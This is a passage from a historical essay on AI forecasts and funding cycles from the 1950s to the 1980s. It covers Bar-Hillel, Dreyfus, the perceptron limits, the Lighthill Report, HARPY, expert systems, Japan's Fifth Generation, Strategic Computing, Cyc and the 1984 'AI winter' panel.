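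His example, which Dreyfus quotes at length, is about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and the grammar fits both. A reader chooses the playpen at once, knowing that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. In "The ink was in the pen", the grammar is the same, but the reader chooses the other meaning. A translator has to make that choice when the target language has a separate word for each meaning.

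A programmer could add a rule about boxes and pens, but the next sentence would depend on another fact. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that even if the list were finite, no machine could search it for every ambiguity. The ambiguities also multiply, since twenty words with two meanings each allow more than a million combinations.

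Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach "not only in the near future but altogether". That was true with the dictionaries and grammars of his time, but "altogether" was wrong. Today's language models usually choose the right meaning of "pen" in his example without being given a list of the sizes of household objects, because they learn such regularities from huge quantities of text. Bar-Hillel partly anticipated this solution when he wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn.

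He was no better than the optimists at predicting dates. In 1959 he mocked a colleague's two-year forecast for a machine that could read a printed page at a glance, then relayed an estimate of five years for a reliable print reader. Four years later the linguist Anthony Oettinger expected print readers to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

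In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw no prospect of useful results soon, but still favoured research on language and on tools to help translators. American funding for machine translation then dried up, according to the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023).

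### What a simple perceptron cannot do

Some researchers had never tried to program rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools, one that modeled intelligence on problem solving and relied on logic, and another that modeled it on learning and relied on statistics. The learning school's best-known machine was the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed with US Navy funding.

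In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no amount of this training can teach it certain tasks. In a simple example, there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the perceptron has to output "yes" if exactly one of them is 1 and "no" otherwise.

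| Inputs | Correct answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 is not above *t* |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | *a* is above *t* |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | *b* is above *t* |
| 1 and 1 | No | *a* + *b* is not above *t* |

The second and third rows require *a* + *b* to be more than 2*t*. The first row requires *t* to be zero or more, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and *a* + *b* must be more than *t*. The last row requires *a* + *b* to be at most *t*, so no weights will work.

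The book's main theorems concern pictures made of dots. Minsky and Papert's perceptron has a first layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the dots, and computes a weighted sum of their outputs. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, it needs at least one detector connected to all the dots. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors connected to more and more dots as the picture grows. A design that worked on a small picture could therefore fail on a larger one, however long it trained.

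Minsky and Papert didn't prove that neural networks in general have these limits. One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the two-input problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its large negative weight then pulls the total back below the threshold. Researchers lacked a good way to train such inner units. Minsky and Papert suspected that studying networks with more layers would be sterile, but this was a judgement, which turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s backpropagation, a method for working out how much each inner weight contributed to an error, made it practical to train several layers.

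The pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had identified what was missing by the early 1960s. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, they complained that no program could generate the features it tested for, so each was limited by its programmer's ingenuity. A trained neural network learns such features in its inner layers.

### A world of blocks

Programs looked most intelligent when their builders gave them a very small world. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, questioned ambiguous or impossible ones, and answered questions about where things were and had been.

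In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the applied mathematician James Lighthill admired this work but explained why it would be hard to scale up. A large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about the table. The program could also settle ambiguities by proving theorems about the table, because the table was so limited. Since it knew every object there, it could interpret "the block on the red one" by checking them all. A larger world has more facts, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially, from 1,024 for ten facts to more than a billion for thirty.

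The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, replying to Lighthill, described another way small worlds mislead. When people prepare a tidy description for a program, they have already done much of the work. Researchers who connected programs to cameras found that shadows and noise added false lines and hid real edges. To locate the lines, a program first needed information about which solid shapes were plausible. Sutherland used this to defend robot research, because researchers encounter problems that a tidy description hides when they build a machine that takes its input directly from the world.

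### Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, which had hired him to evaluate its AI research. He got the job through Stuart, who worked there (Brey 2001). Dreyfus's argument has five steps.

1. Game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all disappointed their researchers. In most of them, an early success on easy cases had led to optimism and then to a standstill.
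2. People avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs, because they don't work through lists of possibilities. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's records notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts calculating. People also separate what is essential from what isn't, and tolerate ambiguity when a rough meaning will do.
3. Researchers replied that people must be searching unconsciously, but they had no independent evidence for this. When Newell and Simon compared the General Problem Solver with a person solving the same logic problem, they found five discrepancies and didn't explain them away.
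4. A digital computer needs its information in explicit, unambiguous pieces, and everyday life doesn't provide a complete list of relevant facts. A horse race might depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the deciding fact.
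5. Large areas of intelligent behaviour therefore can't be programmed on digital computers. Progress there must wait for a different kind of machine, and the only known example is the brain.

Part of Dreyfus's evidence for the second step came from the General Problem Solver. To help it plan, its programmers sorted twelve rules of logic into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the insight the program was supposed to explain, and that people had done it before the program began.

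Dreyfus also attacked how researchers measured progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined it as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He later called this the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step of a continuous path to general intelligence. His argument is a good reason to ask for evidence that a method will keep working, but it doesn't prove that the method won't. The General Problem Solver didn't lead to a machine that could solve problems in general, but chess programs went from losing to a child to beating the world champion, largely by doing more of the searching that Dreyfus had compared to climbing a tree.

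Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's paper vigorously, and Papert wrote a long rebuttal in the late 1960s. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, catalogued under 2004), he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no program could do something because he could not imagine how one would. Papert wrote that colleagues had told him not to bother defending Simon, because others in the field really had made false claims. In 1967 an MIT chess program helped Papert's side by beating Dreyfus, who had written two years earlier that no program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus could fairly reply that he had been describing the programs of 1965, but he had also suggested that programs might be near their limit.

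Papert's objection is strongest against the fourth step. Dreyfus was right that nobody could write down everything a person takes into account, but a computer's instructions can be explicit without anyone having written such a list. A neural network that recognises faces runs exact arithmetic on a digital computer, but its builders don't tell it which features matter. Dreyfus did consider simulating a brain-like device on a digital computer. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long, but learning networks turned out not to need those equations.

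Even the chess player's ability to spot promising moves at a glance has a digital counterpart. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and its network picked out moves worth considering before the search began. It examined far fewer positions than conventional programs. Dreyfus was right that choosing what to look at was a separate ability from calculating, and that the programs of 1965 lacked it, but he wrongly concluded that digital computers couldn't have it.

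In lecture slides, Haigh attributes AI researchers' growing attention to knowledge representation in the 1970s partly to criticism from Dreyfus and others that they had focused naively on methods of reasoning.

### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion to help it decide on grant applications. He spent two months on reading, correspondence and conversations, and sorted AI research into three categories:

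- A, advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures;
- B, building robots, which for Lighthill included any program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, and which he saw as a bridge between the other two;
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, including psychology.

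Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. Their successes came when researchers built detailed knowledge of one subject into their programs. DENDRAL, for example, was good at inferring chemical structures from mass spectrometer measurements because its developers had studied that problem carefully. General methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion. Heuristics helped, but they consisted of human knowledge, so in his view they didn't show that the machine was intelligent. Category B depended most on generality, so it had failed most badly. Lighthill saw no reason to treat AI as one field without category B, and he expected A and C to drift apart over the next 25 years.

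"Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill contrasted these forecasts with what he described as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. That conclusion proved right. He refused to speculate about anything later.

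The report appeared with replies from four scientists. Sutherland argued that category B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding the principles behind intelligent behaviour. He called Lighthill's doubts about large knowledge bases almost an act of faith, because nobody could yet know what better heuristics would achieve. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the leading American researchers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill but thought he had undervalued machine translation, which had failed as a technology but taught researchers a good deal about language.

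McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* raised an objection similar to Sutherland's, that none of Lighthill's categories had room for studying problem solving apart from any application or any brain. McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's comparisons, in which Lighthill praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used conventional engineering and worked better than human pilots. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to guide it to a clear, straight runway. To land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it, an aircraft would need the kind of vision that AI researchers were trying to build.

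McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That was true, but it didn't answer Lighthill's point that they had no general way to avoid it. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would get much better by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year.

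He defended his field but also criticised it. Too many papers, he wrote, had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which the author reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. People who invented general schemes, including the General Problem Solver, had published predictions that depended on those schemes being right, but the schemes were wrong. He rated AI as "only moderately successful" so far.

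Lighthill's judgement of the methods of 1973 was more accurate than his account of what could replace them. He thought that handwriting recognition was completely out of reach, that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and that programs could learn to recognise only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Computers now recognise handwriting and ordinary speech with large vocabularies, mostly using networks that learn from large collections of examples. Lighthill was right that success required a lot of knowledge, but he assumed that people would have to put it in. The networks still face the combinatorial explosion, and they deal with it by learning which few possibilities are worth considering, the same purpose that heuristics served.

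### Was there a first AI winter?

The academic establishment in Britain lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to the overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. But the report may have served more to justify funding cuts than to cause them. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

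ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded the big AI laboratories generously, without competitive review or specific deliverables. After a 1973 law barred it from funding work without direct military relevance, ARPA wanted a clearer military purpose and attached more conditions. Haigh traces the law to Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, so disappointment with AI can't have been the only reason the money became harder to get.

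Many accounts combine these events into a "first AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh argues that it never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

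These figures measure interest in AI rather than funding. SIGART's membership could grow while laboratories lost grants, and Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. He suggests that their researchers shaped the field's memory of the decade because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. If a winter means that both funding and interest fall, the 1970s were not a winter for AI as a whole. American machine translation after 1966 and British AI after 1973 fit this definition much better, and historians generally agree that a wider downturn began in the late 1980s.

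## Expert systems, national programmes and the AI winter, 1971 to 1993

In 1971 ARPA started a five-year programme to build a computer that could understand connected speech. Unlike Simon and Minsky, its planners wrote down in advance how well the machine had to work. Most of the bigger programmes of the 1980s had vaguer goals, and people still argue about what they achieved.

### A thousand words by 1976

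Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), his advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended a machine that could handle 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

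Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives the other targets. The machine had to get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon University group that came closest to meeting the targets.

People run their words together, so a speech program has to guess both where each word begins and which word it is. Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, got 69% of sentences wrong on average. Its second, Dragon, stored every allowed pronunciation of every allowed sentence as a path through one large network and compared all the paths with the recording. This cut the error rate to 51%, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

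HARPY, which the group demonstrated in 1976, used the same kind of network without searching all of it. It went through the recording in order, and at each short segment of sound it kept the best-matching path and those that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest. This method, called beam search, greatly reduces the number of comparisons. If any of 30 words can fill each position in a five-word sentence, there are about 24 million possible sentences, but a program that keeps only the ten best beginnings after each word makes 1,230 comparisons. However, a cough near the start can make the right sentence match poorly, and the program then drops it permanently.

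| | Target set in 1971 | HARPY in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Three men and two women |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing needed | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | About a tenth of that |

Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. He was judging his own group's work, and not always strictly. He credited a sister system, Hearsay-II, with similar accuracy, although by his own figures it misunderstood 16% of sentences using the same grammar. But HARPY did meet the numerical targets.

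DARPA (ARPA until 1972) ended the programme anyway. The National Research Council reports that nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the outset, and that some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. One detail left unsettled was the meaning of "many speakers". HARPY used sound templates tuned to each speaker, and its error rate on strings of digits rose from 2% to 7% when the group used untuned templates.

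HARPY's 1,000-word vocabulary also didn't mean that a 10,000-word system was close. HARPY could recognise only sentences that its builders had put in its network, and Reddy acknowledged that the design needed a lot of memory and was hard to extend to very large vocabularies. Software for general-purpose dictation of continuous speech went on sale in 1997, with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Two former Carnegie Mellon students had founded the company that made it, Dragon Systems, and the software descended from the slow Dragon program that HARPY had beaten. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

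In the 1970s ARPA also wanted milestones from researchers whose work was much harder to measure. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes a Stanford proposal that was strong on ideas but had to be completely restructured to include milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." He had a point, because nobody had a unit for progress in reasoning comparable to counts of words and errors. In August 1975 an ARPA official warned McCarthy that headquarters didn't want to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence. The message survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of the laboratory's files.

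### How an expert system works

An expert system applies rules collected from specialists in one narrow subject. Stanford researchers built MYCIN between 1972 and 1980 to help doctors diagnose blood infections. They kept its rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applies them, so other people could replace the medical rules with their own. Companies were soon selling systems without any rules, called shells, for buyers to fill in.

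The best-known commercial expert system was R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott and his team at Carnegie Mellon built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which parts were missing. Three invented rules show how such a system works.

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no free slot in a cabinet, add another cabinet.
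3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

A customer whose only cabinet is full orders a disk drive. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The full cabinet has no room for the controller, so rule 2 makes the program add a second cabinet. The new cabinet has no power supply, so rule 3 makes the program add one. No more rules apply, so the program stops. Nobody had to write a rule connecting disk drives with power supplies. The program can also justify each extra part by showing the rule that added it.

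By 1986 XCON was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, saving it about $10 million a year. That is an average of $100,000 per system, and paying someone to maintain each one would use up most of it.

The rules needed maintenance. If Digital released a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 would keep adding a second, useless controller until someone changed the rule, and that change might break other rules that assumed every drive had a separate controller. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed each year, which is about twelve changes every working day.

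McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. They also could not detect when a case fell outside their knowledge bases. He pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. The treatment would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules matched bacteria with drugs but did not account for how fast a disease kills.

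Even so, some companies reported good returns, and a 1997 estimate put more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use. The National Research Council blames inflated expectations as much as the technology for the disappointment, and thinks the name "expert system" was part of the problem. Some users switched to "knowledge-based system", a more modest name.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason instead of just calculating. The planners set a target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, where an inference is a step much like applying one of XCON's rules. The planned applications included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

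The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. To make this fast, they designed computers with many processors working at once. The government had spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, when the main project ended in 1992. The project had produced working parallel computers with hundreds of processors and the software to program them, but not the translation system. The government offered the software for free, but few people wanted it because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap.

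So precise targets were not enough. The inference target measured how fast a machine could draw conclusions from the facts it was given, but speed doesn't help it interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" if it has no information about how big a toy box is.

The announcement in Tokyo prompted more spending elsewhere. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain resumed funding AI through its £350 million Alvey programme, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021).

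### Strategic Computing and the vehicle that had to see

The American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA asked for about $600 million over five years to create "machine intelligence technology" with "unprecedented capabilities". It gave yearly budgets for only the first three years, totalling $295 million. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme and then stopped paying for it. In that history, also called *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman put the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion.

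Two of the programme's founders disagreed about how specific its goals should be. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and let uses emerge from that work. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture, with dates attached. Cooper prevailed, and the proposal featured three military applications: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan.

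DARPA wanted the vehicle to cross up to 50 km of open country and reach 60 km/h. It estimated that navigation would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the time averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million. All of this was supposed to fit in at most 15 cubic feet.

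This analysis broke the problem down and gave numbers for what was missing, but the schedule was set less carefully. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws heavily on Roland and Shiman, the official in charge, Clinton Kelly, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After they objected, he and the researchers agreed on a compromise.

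The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract and at first passed its tests.

| Date | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | Followed a road for about 1,000 metres at walking pace, steering by camera for 85% of the way |
| November 1985 | Drove a road course with a sharp curve, where the required speed on the straights was 10 km/h, and turned round at a T-junction |
| 1986 | Drove at 20 km/h on a 10 km course with junctions and some obstacles |
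| Summer 1987 | Chose its own route across country, around gullies, bushes and steep slopes |

These successes hid how fragile the system was. A change in the light or a new shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. The company spent so much time preparing for demonstrations that it had little left to try new methods. In late 1987 Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the work was "too much demo-driven", and DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones. The Army, the intended customer, had never asked for the vehicle, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

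HARPY's targets had more or less ruled out a faked success, because the program had to understand sentences at a stated error rate. The vehicle's milestones specified a speed and a course, so a team could meet them by fitting its software to that course. Each success therefore gave little evidence of how the vehicle would do on a different road.

Carnegie Mellon did better under less pressure. Its researchers had their own vehicle and no yearly speed targets, so they could try promising but slow methods. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, published a neural network that learned to steer from pictures of roads. By 1995 a successor that combined this approach with a hand-built model of the road had steered a van from Washington to San Diego, handling 98% of the trip by itself. Off-road driving took much longer to develop. DARPA announced in January 2026 that its off-road driving programme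 was nearly complete (*RACER finish line*, 2026). Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that the vehicles drove without GPS or pre-mapped routes, at speeds useful to the military. The 1983 idea was feasible, but the technology took about four decades to develop.

The other two applications had mixed results. In March 1988 the pilot's assistant handled a simulated flight that included a stuck fuel valve, but it needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. It later improved but never went into service. The naval planning system was the least glamorous of the three, but the Navy had wanted it from the start. It was in use within five years and cut some planning jobs from 15 hours to 90 minutes.

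Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it produced some remarkable technology. Its managers eventually dropped that goal and carried on under the name "high performance computing".

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at MCC, thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that dead patients don't benefit from antibiotics. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to build the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical, by writing down common-sense knowledge one statement at a time in a form a computer could reason with.

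Lenat was unusual in estimating how much work building Cyc would take. In 1986 he put it at 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He also expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, with people only helping out. By 2017 his team had put in well over 1,000 person-years, about three times his estimate, and the system held about 24 million rules, almost a hundred times his estimate. Cyc still wasn't learning mostly by reading.

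Lenat's project, Cyc, survived as a company and found some paying customers. But Lenat had no way to tell how much common sense there was, so he couldn't know what fraction of it 250,000 rules would cover. His estimate was far too low, though to his credit it was precise and could be checked.

### The winter of the late 1980s

The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes. That figure includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware as well as expert systems.

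The hardware makers were the first to lose business. Many AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented. It ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few others sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. By 1987 much cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough, and suppliers of expert-system shells were rewriting them in ordinary languages. The market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

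This collapse is poor evidence that AI had failed, though people often cite it as proof. The buyers had given up on a type of computer, and a bank that replaced its Symbolics workstation with a Sun might still run the same expert system. Disappointment with the software was a separate problem. It came from brittleness and the cost of upkeep, and it built up more slowly.

In the United States, government funding for AI fell too. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, thought expert systems were little more than clever programming, and he cut AI spending sharply. A panel of AI researchers had already warned of such a downturn in 1984, calling it an "AI winter". Japan's government, by contrast, started another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, when the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992.

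### Was the boom about general AI?

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow systems. He cites a 1982 *Fortune* article that opens with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", but is mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. According to a second article, from 1984, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought that expert systems relied on programming techniques about 20 years old, and that real advances in machine intelligence would need further breakthroughs.

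He also looked at the collection of forecasts behind Armstrong and Sotala's work, which contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. None of them had much to do with expert systems. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Muehlhauser warns, the collection consists largely of forecasts that were easy to find, and because people can expect general AI without publishing a date.

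The national programmes fit his reading less well. Between them, the American and Japanese governments said they would build a vehicle, a cockpit assistant, a translation system and very fast computers. The opening pages of their plans could have suggested that general AI was on its way, since DARPA promised computers with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning" and Japan's planners also talked about machines that would reason. But DARPA gave no date for a machine that could do whatever a person can do. Cyc is the clearest exception, since Lenat sought knowledge that any intelligent program would need and had a rough date for when Cyc would start learning for itself.

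Muehlhauser is mostly right, which weakens the common argument that general AI has been overhyped in repeated cycles. People who make that argument usually count the 1960s and the 1980s as two failures of the same forecast. Prominent researchers in the 1960s did wrongly predict machines with roughly human abilities, but companies and governments in the 1980s mostly overestimated how widely rule-based programs would work and how cheap they would be to maintain. The 1980s mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes a program that does well in one narrow job will do well in the next. But the expert-system boom produced few failed dates for general AI, so anyone using past failures to estimate how often such dates are wrong should count it separately.

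## Why researchers learned to discount announcements

Many of the researchers who distrusted the expert-system boom had watched the forecasts of the 1960s fail. Some had also worked out how mostly honest researchers could keep misleading themselves.

### McDermott's three faults

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, published that year, mocked three mistakes that he thought were damaging the field's credibility and that he admitted making himself.

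McDermott called one of these mistakes the wishful mnemonic. A computer runs a piece of code the same way whatever the programmer names it. But a programmer who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND", McDermott wrote, may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it did some part of understanding. If the loop looks up each word of a sentence in a table and stores the result, then under the name G0034 it is plainly code for looking up words.

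The General Problem Solver's name also overstated what the program could do, since people had to supply the rules and tell it which differences mattered. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that such overstatement was still common decades later. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she quotes IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She adds that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. A program might score well on a test called "reading comprehension" by matching words, without understanding the text.

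McDermott also thought his colleagues had too much faith in natural language. According to a summary by the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, they assumed their problems would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in something like English. One of McDermott's examples is a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. An English speaker can say "the barn" without deciding whether the old and new barns are the same one, but a program has to keep either one record or two. With one record, it has no single answer to "How old is the barn?", and with two, it can't represent a farmer keeping hay in "the barn" for forty years. Sending the English phrase to another part of the program leaves that part with the same choice.

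Language models now do pass instructions to one another in English, but the programs of 1976 had no comparable way to interpret it.

The last fault McDermott described, under the heading "Only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented", is that a researcher lists the shortcomings of version I of his program and then behaves as though he had written version II. Suppose version I answers questions about short stories but fails when a story leaves out something obvious, such as that people pay for their meals in restaurants. The researcher writes that version II will have a store of such facts. Nobody builds it, so nobody finds out how many facts the program would need or whether it could find the right one in time. Other people avoid the topic because it looks finished. Ireson-Paine thought this still happened 33 years later, and not only in AI.

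This fault matters most for judging claims about general AI, because a plan for version II can look very much like a breakdown of the problem. The plan names the subproblems and proposes a method for each, but nobody has run the program.

McDermott ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people and that other fields probably had faults just as bad. He later criticised an attempt by a small group of researchers, inspired by a suggestion from Patrick Hayes, to write down most of common sense in formal logic. He had promoted the idea himself in several papers and a textbook. In a critique that he said he wrote "with special pain", McDermott (1987) drew mostly negative conclusions about what the project had achieved and could achieve.

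### The "AI winter" panel

By the early 1980s, researchers were worried about the enthusiasm for AI. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He said that when money was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Now that AI was fashionable, he feared that romantic expectations would again lead to great disappointment.

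In 1984, more than 3,000 people came to the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, up from about 800 in 1980. Two-thirds of the attendees came from outside universities, according to George Johnson's *Machinery of the Mind* (1984), and a brochure in the exhibition hall read, "We've built a better brain." John McCarthy, who had just finished a year as the association's president, told Johnson that understanding intelligence might take as long as understanding genetics had. Johnson put that at about a century, from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

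The conference ended with a panel discussion, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott opened it by describing a worst case for 1989, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme collapsed, Japan abandoned its Fifth Generation project, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter".

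A Medley of Potpourri credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with the warning at that meeting. Schank was on the panel. Minsky taught a tutorial at the conference but wasn't on the panel.

McDermott thought even a mild version of his scenario was unlikely, but by 1989 something like it had happened. DARPA had cancelled its self-driving vehicle and cut its AI spending, and the market for Lisp machines had collapsed. But Japan's project was still running, and many companies still used expert systems.

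Schank, who worked on language at Yale and had started his own company, explained how a collapse might happen. He worried about large companies whose new AI groups consisted of people who had read a book on the subject, and didn't think it mattered what the public read in magazines. Johnson's *Thinking About Thinking* (1984) reports that Minsky put the number of people doing theoretical work at under a hundred, so there can't have been enough trained people to staff these groups. Schank said that when the groups produced less than their companies expected, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense.

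Schank also described a failed prediction of his own. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought even fifty years might not be enough. He advised asking any company starting an AI effort, "When do you expect what?" He also urged young researchers to keep doing basic science, which he said had become the least appealing job on the market.

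B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said people were looking at a few working systems and assuming that "all it takes is more of the same". He wanted researchers to say what each advance could and couldn't do, so that users knew which problems it would solve. Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, advised researchers who disliked the press coverage to decide what a good story about AI would contain, and to take the public's fears as seriously as its hopes.

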